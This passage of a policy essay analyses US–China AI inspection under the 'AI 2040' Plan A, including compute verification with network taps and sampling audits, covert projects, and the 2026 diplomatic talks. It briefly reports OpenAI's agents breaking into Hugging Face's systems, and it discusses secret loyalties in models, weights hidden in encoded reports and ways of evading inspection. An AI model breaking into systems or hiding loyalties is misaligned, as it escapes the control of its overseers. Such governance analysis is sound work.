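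The objection that reports may produce paperwork without scrutiny is harder to answer. An office that receives a summary every three months needs staff who can tell when the summary is misleading. OpenAI says CAISI needs permanent legal authority, more money, competitive salaries and access to classified computers before taking on major new duties. Penalties may also be too small to change companies' behaviour. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's main duties.

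Volkswagen deceived regulators even though its cars went through official tests. Reporting those test results more often would not have helped. Someone had to measure the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is for auditors to examine the systems a company actually uses, without letting its executives choose which copy the auditors see.

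## Mutual inspection between the United States and China: the AI 2040 plan and the talks of 2026

California's disclosure law gives state officials some knowledge of the companies there, but it does not let the Chinese government check what those companies are building. Americans have no better view of Chinese laboratories. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed that the two countries inspect each other. Its *AI 2040* is a fictional history of how this might happen, offered as a recommendation and not a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

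The group calls its recommendation Plan A. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would begin with the United States and China and later include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, so there would be no international owner like the one in the Baruch Plan.

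### Four degrees of openness

The AI 2040 plan considers four ways to arrange this. In all of them, each government can see how the other country's companies use compute, state-backed thieves cannot get the model weights, and the public can still use frontier models.

| Option | What people outside can see | New models allowed | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
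| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, almost at once | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | 14% |
| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research to see | No | – |

Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded perimeter with American and Chinese auditors, who write reports on what the models can do and how safe they seem. Both sides may remove sensitive passages from the reports. The researchers go home periodically, and AI 2040 expects most leaks to come from what the researchers remember.

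Algorithmic security closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and forbidding them to send anything out, because even a short written report might hide an encoded part of a model's weights. Officials outside could then learn so little themselves that they would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

The last option bans AI research that needs large amounts of compute. Inspectors would only have to check declarations and visit buildings, without seeing anyone's algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed something similar. In the story, the two countries ban this research for about six months in 2029.

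The percentages are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The figure for total transparency is below 100 because some progress comes from better training data, part of which would stay inside. Even filtered transparency would lose nearly half, so it is a weak compromise for a government that mainly wants to protect its methods.

### How research would reach the public

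The group prefers total research transparency, which would require two kinds of data centre. Inference centres only run finished models. Customers can send them any request, but only verified outputs from approved models can leave. Research centres, which train new models and run experiments, are much more dangerous because someone could use one to start an intelligence explosion.

Companies would still own the research centres, with several on each campus. American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to make sure that all activity left a record in one of two internal databases. The closed database would hold the weights, the model's internal activity, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody, including the researchers, could look at its contents directly. The open database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI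 systems that do research.

People outside the campus could not browse the open database, but anyone could request an item from it or pay an AI to search it and write a short report. Everything released this way would also go into a free public database. The public could also buy compute on the campus and run experiments on partially trained models, so a sceptical professor could test a company's safety claims.

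To protect the model weights, all this traffic would share a connection limited to about one megabyte per second, and an auction would decide who used it. A thief who bought the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to copy out a one-terabyte model, and people would notice. With 1 per cent of the connection, the theft would take more than three years, and every stolen piece would go into a public database.

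A hidden project that obtained the weights would not have to train its own model. The weights have to be moved from research centres to inference centres, so both kinds of centre would need security that could withstand an attack by a state.

### Why the group fears bad rules more than hidden projects

The group recommends the option that leaks most because it worries more about bad rules than about covert rivals. Officials would constantly have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to build and whether a company's safety argument for a new model is sound. If research stays secret, the only experts who know enough to advise them work for the companies they regulate. Experts from rival companies would be more eager to expose a competitor's mistakes, but they too would prefer light rules for the whole industry. If companies published the research, anyone could find flaws in a safety argument.

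In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes the restrictions it worked under while preparing a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to show in advance how each question bore on that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months only a few METR employees could see and discuss everything. When a wider group joined them, it raised many points they had not considered. One employee who tested a company's systems from the inside for three weeks had to keep his findings from his own manager.

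This is only one participant's account, but it suggests that confidential audits exclude the people who would have known what to ask, as well as keeping the results from outsiders.

The group admits that, besides the risk of leaks, companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests that provoke a model into misbehaving, if they could not keep the results private. It also admits that leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan, because it would give the companies' best methods to competitors and to China. The METR researcher thinks the plan would be very hard to achieve for the same reasons, and expects a more limited system built on outside auditors.

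### Whether openness would keep power dispersed

Published methods would help weaker companies catch up, so several countries might have models of similar quality. The group thinks this would make both global and national dictatorships less likely. If one government used AI for propaganda, for example, its citizens might get the truth from a foreign model. But a dictator can block foreign AI services just as he blocks foreign websites.

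The group also expects publication to weaken the race between companies. Many researchers value being able to read a model's written reasoning, but a company may try designs that replace it with something unreadable because a competitor might do so first. If every discovery became public immediately, companies would have little reason to try such designs.

This contradicts the race models, in which sharing methods narrows the leader's advantage and pushes everyone to take fewer precautions. But Plan A also has governments limit the pace of progress, so a narrow lead does little harm while the limits hold. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would resume racing from nearly level positions, each with most of the other's methods, and that kind of race is the most dangerous in those models.

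The group's boldest claim is that total transparency would all but eliminate secret loyalties in frontier models, because monitors from both countries would follow every step of training and publish the record. The one exception it makes is if the two governments conspire to hide something.

Another possible gap is that some of the training data, a natural place to plant a loyalty, would sit in the closed database, which no human is allowed to read. Investigators would have to search it with AI tools that might share the loyalty. The record would still make tampering much riskier than it is today, because a plotter could not predict what thousands of outsiders might try. Letting auditors from several countries read the closed training data would make tampering riskier still, but some of that data would then leak.

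A public training record would also not stop a leader who demands obedience openly. The group itself notes that in a constitutional crisis today, real power would lie with the companies and governments that control the machines, whatever was written in a published specification. That would still be true under Plan A, because each government could send soldiers to the data centres on its territory.

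The inspections could even help such a government. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that monitors would have physical access to nearly everything people ask AI to do, in readable form. The plan lets some systems run without recording users' requests, but only older models, on computers equivalent to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. The limit for computers that do keep records is 100 billion, so at those limits only about one millionth of the world's AI would be fully private. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines.

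One of the plan's authors replied to the essay that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban. He added that other plans would leave governments with even more power to watch people, because the public would know less about how AI was trained. A reader then asked why China would accept Plan A with its privacy rules when it could propose the same plan without them. The author's suggested changes would help, but they don't answer that question. Two governments that have agreed to monitor all AI for each other's benefit may both decide that they want to watch their own citizens too.

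### A regime that reads everything and hides its own project

A regime could sign the agreement, learn from everyone else's research and share nothing from a secret project of its own. The AI 2040 plan argues that the secret project would have too few chips. In the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The open projects together therefore have about 200 times as much compute for research as the hidden one.

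The leak estimates show how far open publication would offset this. Let $G$ be the factor by which better algorithms have made the open projects more efficient since the deal, and $f$ the share of that progress that leaks. If $f$ applies to each tenfold improvement equally, the hidden project becomes more efficient by a factor of

$$G^f$$

With a $G$ of 100, that is about 22 under total transparency, 9 under filtered transparency and 2 under algorithmic security. Choosing total over filtered transparency would make the hidden project about 2.5 times as efficient, which matters little beside a 200-fold shortage of chips. Choosing total transparency over algorithmic security would make it more than 11 times as efficient, which is harder to dismiss. The group's main remedy is to keep $G$ small by restricting new algorithms and letting AI improve mostly through more compute. If $G$ were only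 10, the two factors would fall to about 1.6 and 3.4.

These figures leave out anything the hidden team discovers for itself. If the team found a method that needed far less compute, the chip shortage would no longer hold it back, and nobody else would know about the method. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

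The comparison also assumes that the regime wants to overtake other countries. Total transparency would help a ruler who wanted only to control his own population, because he could use the free research, along with half a million good chips, for surveillance and automated policing.

### Checking that both sides comply

Inspectors would start by finding the chips. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply, and that investigators could trace many of the others through the sales records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. It reports the group's estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could visit.

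Inspectors would learn less from American sales records about chips that China makes for itself. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors will have to rely more on records from Chinese factories the longer the two governments wait.

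Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could verify immediately or fairly soon, including how much compute a country has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training or to running finished models. They could also verify the origin of training data and compliance with safety tests. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objects that compute totals would not expose secret development, because a cheat could stay within them while training something forbidden.

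Inspectors would therefore want to examine the work itself. Neither country would trust a monitoring feature built into a chip that the other had designed, so recent proposals put simple devices on the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a tap to every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal them. An auditor can later pick a fingerprint and require the owner to produce the matching data.

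*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from 2026, adds a way to check the originals without leaking them. A computer with no network connection repeats the calculation using the model the owner declared. If the answer differs, the owner was running something else. Running a model is easy to check this way because the computer can reproduce a finished model's answers to a million tokens (fragments of words) from the stored weights, the code and about two megabytes of input. But a large training run would exceed the permitted data or compute by a factor of at least a million.

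The auditor would check only a random sample. If a share $c$ of the records conceals forbidden work and the auditor checks $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-c)^n$$

With 3,000 checks, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner who cheats in one record out of 1,000, but only a 26 per cent chance if the owner cheats in one out of 10,000. Large training runs generate a lot of traffic, so they would be relatively easy to catch. The method depends on recording every fingerprint before the owner knows which ones the auditor will choose.

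The equipment looks affordable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of what the centre cost to build, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion site. The taps can use parts on the market, but engineers still have to work out how to secure them and fit them into a working system. Inspectors may also want to erase a machine's memory to be sure it holds no hidden program. When the engineering company Amodo Design tried this on one rack of computers, the process apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unerased. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a full monitoring system will need another one to two years of work.

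Cryptography might make inspection less intrusive, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct. American inspectors could then confirm, without seeing a Chinese model, that it had passed a test. But in the 2026 design, such proofs are a fallback until they mature, and a proof about one computer would not rule out the existence of another, undeclared one.

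Governments would still need spies and informants to find undeclared sites. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, which would be useful with or without an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, including features on the chips, network taps, analogue sensors and checks that rely on a project's staff. Even if a cheat fooled the taps, an engineer might still report the violation. In a dictatorship, though, an informant would risk far more than a job, and the state could choose its engineers for loyalty.

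Governments could start now with declarations, satellite images, sales records and site visits. These would be enough to find most very large projects, and perhaps to enforce a shutdown. Plan A needs more because it allows advanced research to continue, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same machines.

### What would happen after a violation

In the plan, each country places its data centres where the other could destroy them. AI 2040 and its critics both call this mutually assured compute destruction. If one side expelled the auditors and began racing, the other could destroy its computers, but would lose its own too. Like MAIM, this relies on a threat of sabotage, but the two governments would create the vulnerability on purpose and would have far better information about each other.

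*AI 2040* says much less about how the two countries would settle an ordinary dispute. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while people are using it. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain and shout at each other, and Xi gives in on condition that the United States accept the same ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that countries sign agreements to get a better procedure than this, and that neither country would leave its economy at a rival's mercy without one. It adds that governments can use radar to tell whether missiles are in flight, but would have to rely on quarrelling experts to tell whether an AI project had become an emergency.

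One author replied that bargaining with good information would at least be better than bargaining without it. That is true of most disputes between two governments that want the agreement to last. The argument is less convincing in a crisis, because the plan's only penalty would also ruin the government that imposed it.

The two countries may not want the agreement. The essay puts the American lead at about eight months and doubts that China, which leads in robots, batteries and electricity, would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid falling behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan assumes that the United States would suddenly be able to direct its companies as China does, and that China would become as open to auditors as the United States is. The assumption about China is the more serious problem for inspection, because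 taps can confirm what passes through a cable, but someone has to be free to report it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks of 2026 have so far produced much less than mutual inspection. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints this beside the Chinese State Council's statement, which calls the technology AI but confirms the dialogue and the channel. These are the firmest results because both governments announced them in writing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

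Neither statement explains what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel seemed less settled by November, when The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear.

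A working incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's computers the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the sending government decides what to disclose, and the receiving government has no right to inspect data centres, count chips or read training records. A regime secretly preparing to dominate others would have no reason to report its progress.

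In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use their dialogue next to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His statement was not a joint commitment. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

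Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

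American officials made larger claims after the talks. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Trump said the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

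Even if both governments confirmed the military understanding, it would do little to prevent a seizure of power. The human who gives the order could be the ruler, with no soldier left to refuse it. Bessent spoke only of military decisions, so automated police would presumably fall outside the rule. Other states would also have trouble checking compliance, because a weapon that needs a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

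Neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. Exchanging lists of large data centres would be a modest first step towards inspection, since each government could check most of the other's list by satellite before admitting inspectors to its own sites.
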